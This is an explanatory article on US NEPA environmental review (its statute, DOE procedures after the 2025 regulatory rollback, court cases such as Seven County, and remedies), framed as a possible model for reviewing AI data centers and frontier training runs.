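# Environmental impact review under NEPA as a model for reviewing frontier AI projects

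## What does NEPA require, and how does a review run from start to finish?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. Agencies have since applied it to dams, highways, pipelines and mines. Could this procedure also govern the construction of AI data centers, and could a similar one govern the training of frontier AI models?

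A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses networked computers and their power and cooling equipment. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The run happens inside data centers, which draw power and water at known places, but the trained model can have effects wherever somebody uses it.

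### The statute and its purpose

Section 101 of the act, titled *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* in the U.S. Code, commits the federal government to maintaining conditions in which "man and nature can exist in productive harmony", for present and future generations. It lists population growth, industrial expansion and "new and expanding technological advances" among the pressures on nature that prompted the law.

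Under section 102(2)(C), NEPA's central provision, the responsible official must include a "detailed statement" with every proposal for a major federal action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment. A major federal action is one under substantial federal control and responsibility. The duty is procedural in that it requires study and disclosure, and courts have found nothing in NEPA that requires or forbids a particular outcome.

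The environmental impact statement (EIS) was a late addition to the bill. Senators Henry Jackson and Ted Stevens introduced the bill in February 1969 to fund environmental research and create a Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). At a Senate hearing that April, witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, urged Congress to add an "action-forcing" mechanism, which became the EIS. The House bill had no such mechanism, but negotiators from the two chambers kept the Senate's version in December, and NEPA became the first federal statute to use impact statements.

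An EIS must cover five points. Congress reworded four of them in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, mostly to narrow them.

| Subject | Wording of 1970 | Wording since June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | The environmental impact of the action | Only "reasonably foreseeable" effects |
| Unavoidable harm | Any adverse effects that cannot be avoided | Only those that are reasonably foreseeable |
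| Alternatives | Alternatives to the action | A reasonable range that is technically and economically feasible and meets the purpose and need, plus the negative impacts of taking no action |
| Time | Local short-term uses against long-term productivity | Unchanged |
| Commitments | Irreversible commitments of resources | Irreversible commitments of federal resources |

The change in the last row matters for private projects on public land. A developer's own fuel and equipment no longer fall under that heading, although burning the fuel can still count as an effect. Congress may change the law again. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025) shows the changes that the SPEED Act, still a bill in November 2025, would make to the statute.

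Section 102(2)(C) also requires the head of the lead agency to consult every federal agency with legal jurisdiction or special expertise, and obtain its comments, before completing the statement. The agency must then make the statement available to the President, CEQ and the public. The subsection does not require anyone to ask the public for its views. Regulations imposed that requirement for most of NEPA's history, which is why their withdrawal in 2025 mattered so much.

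### Three levels of review

Most federal actions never receive an EIS. An agency first decides whether NEPA applies. The law has a long list of exceptions, and this decision determines which private projects it covers. If NEPA applies, the agency chooses among three levels of review based on the likelihood of a significant effect. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), in the version of 13 July 2026, set a fixed order for making that choice.

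The department first checks whether the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has found normally have no significant effect. Before using one, it must find that the proposal fits the class and that nobody has split a larger project into parts to make each look small (segmentation). The department does not count a phased project as segmented if each phase ends in a real decision about whether to continue. It must also check for extraordinary circumstances, such as "unique or unknown risks". These rule out the exclusion only if the department concludes that a significant adverse effect is likely, or does not know what the effect would be. An applicant may redesign the project to fit the exclusion. The department posts most of these determinations online, generally within two weeks, and takes no comments on them.

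If no exclusion fits, the department may rely on an earlier study of the same action. Otherwise, if a significant effect is unlikely or its likelihood is unknown, the department writes an environmental assessment (EA). This is a shorter study that covers the purpose of the action, the alternatives, and the foreseeable effects in enough detail to judge whether those effects are significant. It leads either to a full EIS or to a "finding of no significant impact", which closes the review. The department can base that finding on measures that would keep the effects below the threshold of significance, whether they are conditions it can enforce or voluntary promises. It must post the EA and the finding on its website, but it can decide whether to invite comments beforehand.

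An agency prepares an EIS when a significant effect is likely. The department uses its own expert judgment, rather than a numerical threshold, to decide whether an effect is significant. It considers the location and weighs short- and long-term effects, benefits and harms, public health, the economy and Americans' quality of life. An effect is reasonably foreseeable if "a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account" when making a decision.

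*NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives an idea of how common each type of review is. Its files from the Energy Department, up to October 2023, include 31,377 for categorical exclusions, 2,354 for EAs and 2,410 for EISs. An exclusion file averages about two pages and an EIS file about 180. A single EIS can fill several files, so there are fewer EISs than EIS files.

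### One impact statement, step by step

Suppose a company wants to lease Energy Department land for a data center, and the department has concluded that the lease is likely to have significant effects. If several federal agencies must make decisions about the project, they choose one to lead the review.

The company may write the EIS itself or hire a contractor to do it. The EIS must then disclose that the company or its contractor wrote it, and the department must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. The department cannot delegate the choice of review level, formal consultation with Tribal governments or the final decision.

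The review opens with a public notice of intent, in which the department describes the project, the alternatives and effects it expects to study, the permits the project needs and the schedule. Section 107(c) of the act, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires every such notice to ask the public for relevant studies and for comments on alternatives and impacts. Munikoti and colleagues report that agencies usually allow 30 days. During that time, a neighbor worried about groundwater can send in well records or propose a different cooling system.

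The department uses those comments in scoping, the early step in which it decides which effects and alternatives the review will study. It may do this internally or hold public meetings. For any effect it sets aside at this stage, it gives a brief explanation in the EIS instead of a detailed analysis.

The next step is the statement of purpose and need, which is often only a paragraph or two but determines much of the rest of the review. When a private applicant is involved, the department says that the applicant's goals should inform the statement. If the stated purpose is to provide land for large-scale AI computing, a solar farm on the same site does not count as an alternative, because it would not meet that purpose. The public can argue for a broader purpose when commenting on the notice.

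The department then analyzes the proposed action, a reasonable range of feasible alternatives and the option of no action. For the data center, the alternatives might be another parcel, a smaller campus or a different power supply. They must meet the proposal's purpose and, where there is an applicant, the applicant's goals. The department must briefly explain why it dropped any alternatives early. For the no-action option, the statute requires analysis of the *negative* environmental impacts of not going ahead, and the department allows itself to analyze only those. An EIS can therefore describe the harm of leaving a site empty without giving equal space to the benefits.

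To judge a project's effects, the reviewers need a description of the affected environment, including the aquifer, air, wildlife and nearby towns. The department wants this description to be no longer than the analysis requires and warns against an "encyclopedic" account.

The study of effects is the core of the document. Effects may be ecological, aesthetic, historic, cultural, economic, social or medical, but each needs a reasonably close causal link to the action. An effect does not count merely because it would not have happened without the project. Exhaust from the data center's backup generators would count, but the department would normally treat a power plant that another company later builds elsewhere to meet the demand as a separate project and leave it out. Reviewers may work from existing data. They need new research only where it is essential to the choice and its cost and duration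 are reasonable. Where they cannot get information on those terms, the department tells them to state that it is missing.

For decades agencies published the result as a draft EIS. Outsiders had the most to work with at this stage, because they could read the analysis and challenge it while the agency could still change it. Since the regulations were rescinded in 2025, agencies have had no general requirement to publish a draft. Special rules apply to certain large infrastructure projects, which federal law calls "covered projects". The U.S. Code's *Coordination of required reviews* requires agencies to carry out their separate reviews of such a project at the same time where practicable. In the 2020 edition of the Code, the same section normally allows 45 to 60 days for comments on a draft.

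The department must seek comments from federal agencies with jurisdiction or expertise, whether or not it prepares a draft. It consults affected state, Tribal and local agencies "as appropriate", and may ask anyone else for comments if it thinks they will help.

The department then completes the final EIS and files it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), together with the comments it solicited and its responses to them. EPA announces the document in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the department posts the full text online.

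After an EIS, an agency states its choice and its reasons in a record of decision. The department must choose from the alternatives it analyzed, and it may put the decision in another kind of document, such as a departmental order. It may also decide on the day the EIS comes out. If it does, anyone who then finds an error in the analysis is too late to raise it before the decision, and the remaining remedy is a lawsuit.

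An EIS identifies ways to mitigate harm, which can mean avoiding it, reducing it, repairing the damage or compensating for it. For the data center, that might mean recycling cooling water or building on a smaller footprint. NEPA does not require the department to adopt any of these measures. The department also reads the act as not authorizing it to impose them, so a binding condition needs another source of authority, such as the terms of a lease. According to *DOE NEPA documents*, an archived Department of Energy glossary, the department's former rules had it draw up a "mitigation action plan" explaining how it would carry out the commitments in an EIS and its record of decision. The 2026 procedures do not include such a plan in their definitions.

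A review can reopen. The department must supplement an EIS if a major federal action has yet to occur and either the project has changed substantially in ways that matter to the environment, or the department decides that there are substantial new circumstances or information about adverse effects. For example, if the company doubles the size of its campus before the department signs the lease, the department probably has to supplement the EIS. If the campus is already running and the department has no decision left to make, new information does not require a supplement. In doubtful cases, the department may write a short "supplement analysis" to decide whether a supplement is needed, and it publishes the result for information only.

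### Deadlines and page limits

Before 2023 the statute set no time or page limits. The Fiscal Responsibility Act gave agencies one year to finish an EA and two years to finish an EIS. The clock starts on the earliest of three dates: when the agency determines that it needs the document, when it tells an applicant for a right-of-way that the application is complete, or when it issues a notice of intent. Earlier work does not count toward the limit, even if the agency spends months gathering information before it decides which level of review is needed. For an EIS, the Department of Energy stops the clock when EPA's notice appears in the Federal Register. If an EA has led to the EIS, the two years normally run from the start of the EA.

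An agency that cannot meet a deadline must consult the applicant and may then extend the deadline only by as much time as it needs. The Energy Department tells its staff to publish by the deadline "in as substantially complete form as is possible".

The text of an EA may not exceed 75 pages. An EIS may run to 150, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Citations and appendices do not count, but the department forbids its staff to move analysis into an appendix to avoid the limit. Past statements were much longer. In a CEQ sample from 2013 to 2018, which Munikoti and colleagues cite, the average final EIS had 661 pages and the average draft 575. The department also wants an official to certify that the EIS covers what matters most, and that anything it omits or treats briefly was "comparatively unimportant or frivolous". The department therefore judges its own omissions unless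 someone challenges them in court.

### The end of the government-wide regulations

NEPA's text is short, and CEQ wrote most of the procedure that Americans came to associate with it. President Nixon authorized the council to issue guidelines in 1970, and most agencies followed them voluntarily. President Carter gave it the power to issue binding regulations in 1977. These became binding on federal agencies on 30 July 1979, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Program History*. The regulations defined the terms that the statute left open, set rules for draft, final and supplemental statements, and established the comment process, as ACUS describes. An agency could add its own rules, but a highway review and a reactor review followed the same basic sequence.

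CEQ withdrew the regulations in 2025, but the statute stayed in force, including the new deadlines and the requirement that every notice of intent request comments. Without common regulations, each agency had to decide which of the old steps to keep. The lawyer Chilakamarri reports in *FERC and DOE roll back NEPA rules to accelerate permitting* that the Energy Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate pipelines and electricity transmission, both announced revised procedures on 30 June 2025.

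The Energy Department based its version on the 2023 amendments, two executive orders, CEQ's withdrawal and a Supreme Court ruling of 29 May 2025, according to its *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures* page. That ruling, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, requires courts to defer to agencies in NEPA cases. The department began using the new procedures on the day it announced them. For the first few days, the old regulations still prevailed in any conflict unless they were inconsistent with the amended statute, as the Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (June 2025)* (2025) explains. An interim rule removed most of those regulations on 3 July. The public could comment on the rule until 4 August, a month after it took effect, according to the Federal Register notice from the Department of Energy (2025).

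According to the Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Rulemaking (2025)* (2025), the rule kept three things in the Code of Federal Regulations: the categorical exclusions, the list of routine actions outside NEPA, and a provision for emergencies. The instructions for preparing an environmental assessment (EA) or an environmental impact statement (EIS) moved into guidance.

### What the Energy Department must still do in public

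The Department of Energy once required an unusual number of public meetings. In 1990, by the department's own account, the Secretary of Energy ordered a scoping meeting for every EIS and a hearing on every draft, and the department added both requirements to its regulations in 1992. In 2018 it was still advising staff on how to distribute draft, final and supplemental statements (Department of Energy, 2018). The procedures that replaced those rules have fewer steps.

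| Step in an EIS | Former rules | Procedures of 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | The department "shall" publish one | It "should" publish one |
| Request for comments in the notice | Mandatory | Mandatory, by statute |
| Public scoping meeting | Mandatory | Optional |
| Draft EIS | Mandatory | Optional |
| Public hearing on the draft | Mandatory | Optional |
| Comments from expert federal agencies | Mandatory | Mandatory, by statute |
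| Publication of the final EIS | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Publication of the decision | Mandatory | Mandatory, but possibly on the same day as the EIS |

The top two rows are hard to reconcile. The statute guarantees the general public only one invitation to comment, which is part of the notice of intent. The former regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Procedures*, required that notice, but the department's new text only recommends it. An office that skipped the notice would have trouble defending that under the statute, which plainly assumes there will be one. In the most minimal EIS process that the procedures clearly allow, the public comments once, before any analysis exists, and next hears from the department when it publishes the finished EIS, perhaps together with its decision.

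As an exception to publication, the department withholds classified and confidential material, putting it in a separate appendix if it can. If the rest of the document would be essentially meaningless, the department withholds all of it from the public and uses it internally. A data center for weapons research, or one whose design the company treats as a trade secret, could fall under that provision.

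These steps have not changed since the summer of 2025. The chapter on impact statements is the same in the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2025), dated 30 June 2025, as in the July 2026 version. The two revisions in summer 2026 only added to the list of exclusions. The department's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (June 16, 2026)* (2026) added two classes of action from the Department of Agriculture, and its *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (July 13, 2026)* (2026) added one from the Coast Guard.

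The Department of Energy describes its NEPA procedures as guidance that creates no legal rights or obligations, and it reserves the discretion to depart from them case by case. It must still meet duties that are also in the statute, such as publishing the EIS, but even a mandatory step may not bind it if the step appears only in the procedures. The department had earlier worked from guidelines, from 1979 to 1992, and turned them into regulations after the Secretary issued a notice in 1990 to correct deficiencies in how it complied with NEPA.

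The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of Energy* (2025) describes the new procedures as limiting both the opportunities for public comment and the kinds of effects that agencies must analyze. The Clean Air Task Force, which promotes nuclear, geothermal and other low-carbon power, objected more sharply. In its comments, CATF (2025) urged the department to reconsider both the move to guidance and the cuts to comment periods and scoping. It predicted less consistent reviews and more uncertainty for project sponsors, who can cite their compliance with written regulations if a neighbor sues.

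## What can a court do when a review is missing or poor?

A neighbor who thinks the Energy Department reviewed a data center badly can sue the department under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which allows people harmed by a federal agency's decision to ask a judge to set it aside. NEPA itself gives a right to sue only to project sponsors whose agency misses a deadline, and only since 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes one of the first attempts to use that right. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, sued in February 2024 over the two-year limit on its EIS. The judge found the suit premature because the agency could still meet or extend the deadline, and did not let conservation groups join the case.

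### Getting a case heard

The neighbor must show that she has standing, meaning an injury that the decision caused and that a court can remedy. Judges are lenient about the remedy in NEPA cases, so she only has to show that a better review could conceivably lead the department to change its decision, not that it would have stopped the lease. Her injury can be the lost enjoyment of a landscape. Financial loss alone is not enough, so a rival developer with no environmental interest at stake would fail. Someone who fears AI in general but has no tie to the site would probably fail too, because courts do not hear "generalized grievances". An environmental group can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing.

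Under the APA, a plaintiff must also normally wait for final agency action, a step that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A draft EIS typically does not qualify. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that an agency had not taken final action by adopting an EIS, because it had not yet issued a record of decision.

The Supreme Court is considering how early someone can sue over a missing review. The Air Force blows up expired munitions on Tarague Beach in Guam, above the island's main source of drinking water, and applied to renew its hazardous-waste permit without a NEPA review. A local group, Prutehi Guåhan, sued in January 2022. According to the case summary at Oyez, the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, lack of final agency action and failure to state a claim, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states and Guam,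 reversed on all three grounds. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Air Force disputes the Ninth Circuit's holding that the application was final agency action even though the permit was still pending.

The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the case. Its ruling could also affect whether a specialized permitting program can limit NEPA review that duplicates it (Beveridge & Diamond, *Supreme Court Poised to Revisit NEPA and RCRA*, 2026). At the argument on 7 October 2026, the justices seemed wary of shutting the group out (Lyskawa, *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*, 2026). Hawaiʻi Public Radio expects a ruling by the summer of 2027 (*Guam’s battle over beach detonations goes to the Supreme Court*, 2026).

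Once a decision is final, a plaintiff generally has six years to sue. Congress has set shorter limits of 150 days for certain transportation approvals and at most two years for covered infrastructure projects.

Courts also expect a plaintiff to have raised her objection with the agency during the comment period. A judge may refuse to hear an issue that nobody raised, unless the flaw was so obvious that the agency should have seen it. If the Energy Department publishes no draft, a court could hardly fault the neighbor for not pointing out a mistake in an analysis that did not yet exist. But it might still refuse to hear an argument about an alternative or effect that she could have suggested in response to the notice of intent.

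### The "hard look"

A judge hears the case without a jury, usually on the agency's record, and asks whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In NEPA cases, courts have long said that agencies must take a "hard look" at environmental effects. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

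The judge does not redo the agency's science. In a 2023 case that the Congressional Research Service cites, the Federal Aviation Administration had estimated construction noise as though only one machine would run at a time. The Ninth Circuit called this a fundamental error. A reader with no training in acoustics could have spotted it. If the agency had modeled all the machines together and chosen one reasonable formula over another, it would probably have won.

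A plaintiff can also challenge an agency's choice of review level. The Forest Service once created a categorical exclusion for clearing flammable brush and timber on up to 1,000 acres and for controlled burns on up to 4,500 acres. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because the service had gathered data only to justify the exclusion, had not explained why many such projects together would be harmless, and had set no criteria to keep each project below the threshold of significance.

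### How the duty became procedural

NEPA's text does not say what happens to an agency that ignores it. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, addressed this in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The commission licensed nuclear power plants, including a contested one at Calvert Cliffs on the Chesapeake Bay. Its rules allowed licensing boards to disregard its staff's environmental reports unless somebody raised an environmental issue. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that merely including a report in the file did not satisfy the act. Agencies had to weigh environmental costs throughout the process, and courts would enforce that duty.

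Wright went further and suggested that judges could overturn a decision that plainly gave the environment too little weight. *The Supreme Court's welcome course correction on permitting*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes this case as the start of decades in which the D.C. Circuit used NEPA "to thwart development". The Supreme Court kept Wright's enforceable duty but, over the next two decades, ruled out overturning decisions because of how much weight they gave the environment.

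In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected two D.C. Circuit rulings on nuclear reactors, deciding the cases together. In the first, about a reactor in Vermont, the D.C. Circuit had found the licensing commission's procedures for studying nuclear waste inadequate, although they met the minimum set by the Administrative Procedure Act. In the second, about two reactors in Michigan, it had faulted the commission for not examining energy conservation as an alternative to building them. Judges may not impose on an agency their "own notion of which procedures are 'best'", according to the syllabus of *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC*, and the commission had not acted arbitrarily in setting conservation aside when its advocates had said so little about it. The opinion described NEPA's demands on agencies as "essentially procedural".

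*Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) applied this to an agency's final choice. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had approved low-income housing on a site in Manhattan. It had considered other sites and rejected them because moving the project would delay it by two years or more. An appeals court ruled that the department should have given environmental concerns, including the concentration of low-income housing in one area, more weight than delay. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, holding that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a court has no further role in the choice.

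The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, in a valley with a large herd of mule deer. Its EIS discussed ways to reduce the harm to air quality and wildlife outside the resort, but most were steps that state and local governments might take. According to the Supreme Court's official report, the appeals court found the EIS inadequate partly because it read NEPA as imposing a "substantive duty" on agencies. On that reading, the Forest Service had to mitigate the damage and needed a developed plan for doing so.

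The justices unanimously disagreed. An EIS must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but the agency need not adopt any of it or have a finished plan before it acts. The Court also held that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire deer herd would be lost, as long as it had first studied and disclosed that loss.

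*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, a companion case decided the same day, dealt with information that arrives after the EIS. Opponents of the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon argued that new studies of fish and soil required a second supplement. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' reasons for not writing one. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinion of its own experts, even if a judge would find the other side more convincing.

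### Seven County and the Utah railway

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (29 May 2025) was about how much an agency had to study under NEPA. By then, nobody seriously disputed that the statute was procedural. A group of Utah counties wanted about 85 miles of new track to connect the Uinta Basin, which produces a waxy crude oil, to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new rail lines, prepared an EIS of more than 3,600 pages and approved the project with environmental conditions. The Board did not examine in detail the "upstream" effects of companies drilling more wells to fill the trains, or the "downstream" effects of refineries on the Gulf Coast processing the oil.

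Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly in their favor and vacated parts of both the EIS and the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that more oil production was the railway's undisputed purpose, and that the board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits. The court therefore held that the board had to study the effects of drilling and refining, even though it regulated neither.

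All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said the D.C. Circuit had not deferred enough to the board. An agency preparing an EIS must choose how far to look and how much detail to include, and courts should give those choices "substantial deference" if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He also said the D.C. Circuit had misread NEPA, which focuses on the proposed action. The wells and refineries were separate projects, and the board did not have to study them merely because they were foreseeable or because the railway would help bring them about. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project under review.

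In the opinion, Kavanaugh acknowledged that a project's own effects can reach other places or later years, as when polluted runoff flows into a distant river, and that it can be hard to tell whether two projects are separate. Agencies decide those cases too, and courts defer to reasonable decisions.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. A railway must carry whatever lawful freight its customers bring, so the board could not have rejected the line because of what people would do with the oil, and studying those effects could not have changed its decision. The Energy Department, by contrast, can decline to lease its land for many reasons. Under Sotomayor's test it might therefore have to study a power plant that another company would build to serve a data center, while under the majority's test it can treat the plant as a separate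 project.

The Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus called the decision "a major cutback" in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025). He said the Court had categorically barred consideration of upstream and downstream effects, which had "not been the NEPA law for 50 years". He was right about the scale of the change, but "barred" is too strong, because agencies may still choose to study those effects even though courts can't require it. In an analysis of the ruling subtitled *All of a Sudden, Sweeping Deference to Federal Agencies is a "Bedrock Principle"*, Glicksman (2025) objects to the Court's new deference to agencies. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the same Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. Kavanaugh answered that NEPA cases mostly involve questions of fact and judgment, which *Loper Bright* did not address.

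### Wins and losses since the ruling

Agencies were already winning most NEPA appeals, and they now win almost all. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* (Danko, Hernandez and Wagner) counts 31 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. They won 11 of the 12 cases decided after *Seven County*, with one mixed result, which leaves 11 wins in the 19 cases before it. The numbers are small, but the shift is large and fits the language of the opinions. Danko's 2026 talk, *Recent U.S. Case Law*, reports that agencies had won every appeal decided so far that year.

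After the Supreme Court reversed its ruling, the D.C. Circuit quickly changed course. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports that the court upheld federal approval of a gas pipeline in Tennessee and declared that "after *Seven County*, the era of searching NEPA Review is over". The Sierra Club had argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission should have reviewed the pipeline together with the new gas-fired power plant it would supply, but lost because the commission has no authority over the plant.

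In December 2025, the American College of Environmental Lawyers expected the real test to come in the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, which cover much of the country's public land. Both courts had mostly upheld the government's decisions that year. The Ninth Circuit upheld a 2,500-acre logging project in Oregon, and the Tenth Circuit upheld a roundup of wild horses, holding that the government did not have to study the increased grazing that might follow.

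The Ninth Circuit issued the one mixed ruling, on Willow, an oil project in Arctic Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management had considered only alternatives that would fully develop the company's leases, then approved a version that did not, without adequately explaining why. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of trial and appeals court rulings, puts the agencies' win rate at over 80 percent and describes two losses in the trial courts. A judge in Washington State threw out a Forest Service review because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. In Alaska, the Forest Service lost because its statement of purpose included growth projections that decided the outcome in advance.

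In these three cases the agency had contradicted itself, been too vague or prejudged the answer. A plaintiff can still win by using the agency's own documents to show such a fault, but is much less likely to win by arguing that the agency should have investigated further.

Plaintiffs' position may weaken again. Most of the rulings so far concern reviews that agencies carried out under the old government-wide regulations, which expressly required them to study cumulative effects, the combined effects of a project and others around it. WilmerHale found that this was one of the few points on which agencies remained vulnerable. Many of the new procedures drop the requirement, so plaintiffs will have less written law to hold an agency to.

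### What a winning plaintiff gets

A court that finds a violation can just declare it, but it usually also sends the matter back to the agency to correct (remand). Both sides care whether the approval stays in force in the meantime. If the court vacates the approval, the project loses its legal permission until the agency decides again, but if the court remands without vacatur, the developer can keep building while the agency corrects the violation.

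Under the APA, courts have ordinarily vacated, or set aside, an approval that lacked a proper review, especially where the agency did no review. Judges weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that vacatur would cause, and they have lately leaned toward leaving approvals in place. Danko and colleagues found three appeals in 2025 in which the remedy was the main issue, and the courts vacated in none of them. In one, about gas export terminals in Texas, the D.C. Circuit did not think the errors justified disrupting the projects. In another, about tourist flights over parks near San Francisco, immediate vacatur would have hurt the challengers who had won, because it would have removed a plan that limited the flights.

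In *Seven County*, the Court also recognized that a violation does not always require vacatur, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025). The opinion suggests that an approval can stand unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. As a result, Marotta (2025), in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead despite errors in their reviews. WilmerHale points out that a developer who has already started construction has a stronger argument against vacatur, which gives developers a reason to start early.

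An injunction goes further than vacatur because it orders someone to stop, on pain of contempt. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sought limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the noise can injure whales. The Navy had written an EA but no EIS. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before the case is over must show that she is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely and not merely possible, that the balance of hardships favors her, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged, mainly because it gave more weight to realistic training than to the possible harm to whales.

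*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) extended this approach to injunctions issued after a plaintiff has won. The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to plant alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller, again with only an EA. Some farmers sued, and a trial judge found that NEPA required an EIS, vacated the approval and banned almost all new planting nationwide. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that a NEPA violation creates no presumption in favor of an injunction and that a court should not issue one if vacatur would protect the plaintiff well enough. The department finished its EIS in December 2010 and approved the alfalfa without restrictions the next month, after a delay of almost four years.

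Willow followed a similar course. A judge threw out the first approval in 2021. The bureau then wrote a supplemental EIS and approved the project again in 2023, with three of the five drilling pads the company wanted. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit found the bureau's new explanation inadequate but left the approval in place.

Delay can still end a project that courts have no power to refuse. At Elk Creek, a court order stopped construction in 1987, when the dam was about a third of its planned height. The Corps won in the Supreme Court two years later but never finished the dam, and in 2008 it cut a gap through the structure to let salmon pass. Nobody built the ski resort in the Methow Valley either, although the Forest Service won that case outright. A developer with less money or patience than the federal government may give up sooner, so opponents have a reason to sue even when the most they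 can win is a second study.

A plaintiff who wants a court to block a project permanently needs a law that forbids the result. Opponents of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee first sued under NEPA, and in 1972 a judge halted construction until the Tennessee Valley Authority produced an adequate EIS. Work resumed in 1973, after it had done so. The reservoir would destroy the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter, so the opponents then sued under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardize a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly complete dam, and further study could not have lifted the order. Congress had to pass an exemption the following year before the authority could fill the reservoir.

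## Which AI data centers does NEPA reach?

Plaintiffs have these remedies only where NEPA applies, and it does not apply to most private data centers. Suppose a company buys farmland, gets county approval and pays for the building itself. The state may regulate its wells and exhaust, but no federal agency has a decision to make, so NEPA requires no review, regardless of the size of the campus or what the company trains there.

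NEPA reaches a mostly private project only if the project needs a federal decision, such as a permit, lease or grant. But under a 1974 law, no action under the Clean Air Act counts as a major federal action, so an air permit for the gas turbines beside a data center does not trigger NEPA review, even if EPA issues it.

### What Congress excluded in 2023

For decades the threshold for NEPA review was low. *Major Federal action* (2016), the Council on Environmental Quality's old government-wide regulation, covered actions "potentially subject to Federal control and responsibility". In 2023 Congress replaced "potentially" with "substantial" and let the agency carrying out the action determine whether it meets the test. Congress also listed seven exclusions, now in the U.S. Code.

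| Not a major federal action | What it means for data centers |
|---|---|
| A non-federal action with no or minimal federal funding, or with no or minimal federal involvement where the agency cannot control the outcome | Keeps most private projects out |
| General revenue-sharing funds that leave the agency no power to enforce conditions on their use | A state could spend such money on a site |
| Loans, loan guarantees and other aid over whose use or effect the agency lacks sufficient control | Matters most for subsidized projects |
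| Certain loan guarantees from the Small Business Administration | Too small to matter for a large campus |
| Civil or criminal enforcement | Suing a polluting data center needs no review |
| Activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States | Could cover federal support for a data center abroad |
| Decisions in which the agency has no discretion | Covers approvals an agency must give once an applicant qualifies |

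Under the better reading of the first exclusion, a federal permit is itself a federal action, whoever pays for the project, and agencies still review private projects on that basis. But because an "or" joins the exclusion's two halves, someone could argue that a private project with no federal money is exempt even if it needs a federal permit. That reading would exempt a large share of the mines and pipelines that agencies have reviewed since 1970.

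### Land, wetlands, money and power

NEPA's reach is strongest over data centers on federal land. An agency can refuse to lease a site for a data center or attach conditions to the lease, and the purpose of the lease is to let the company build there. The agency therefore has to consider the construction and operation of the whole campus on the leased land, as with the projects planned on Energy Department land at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky.

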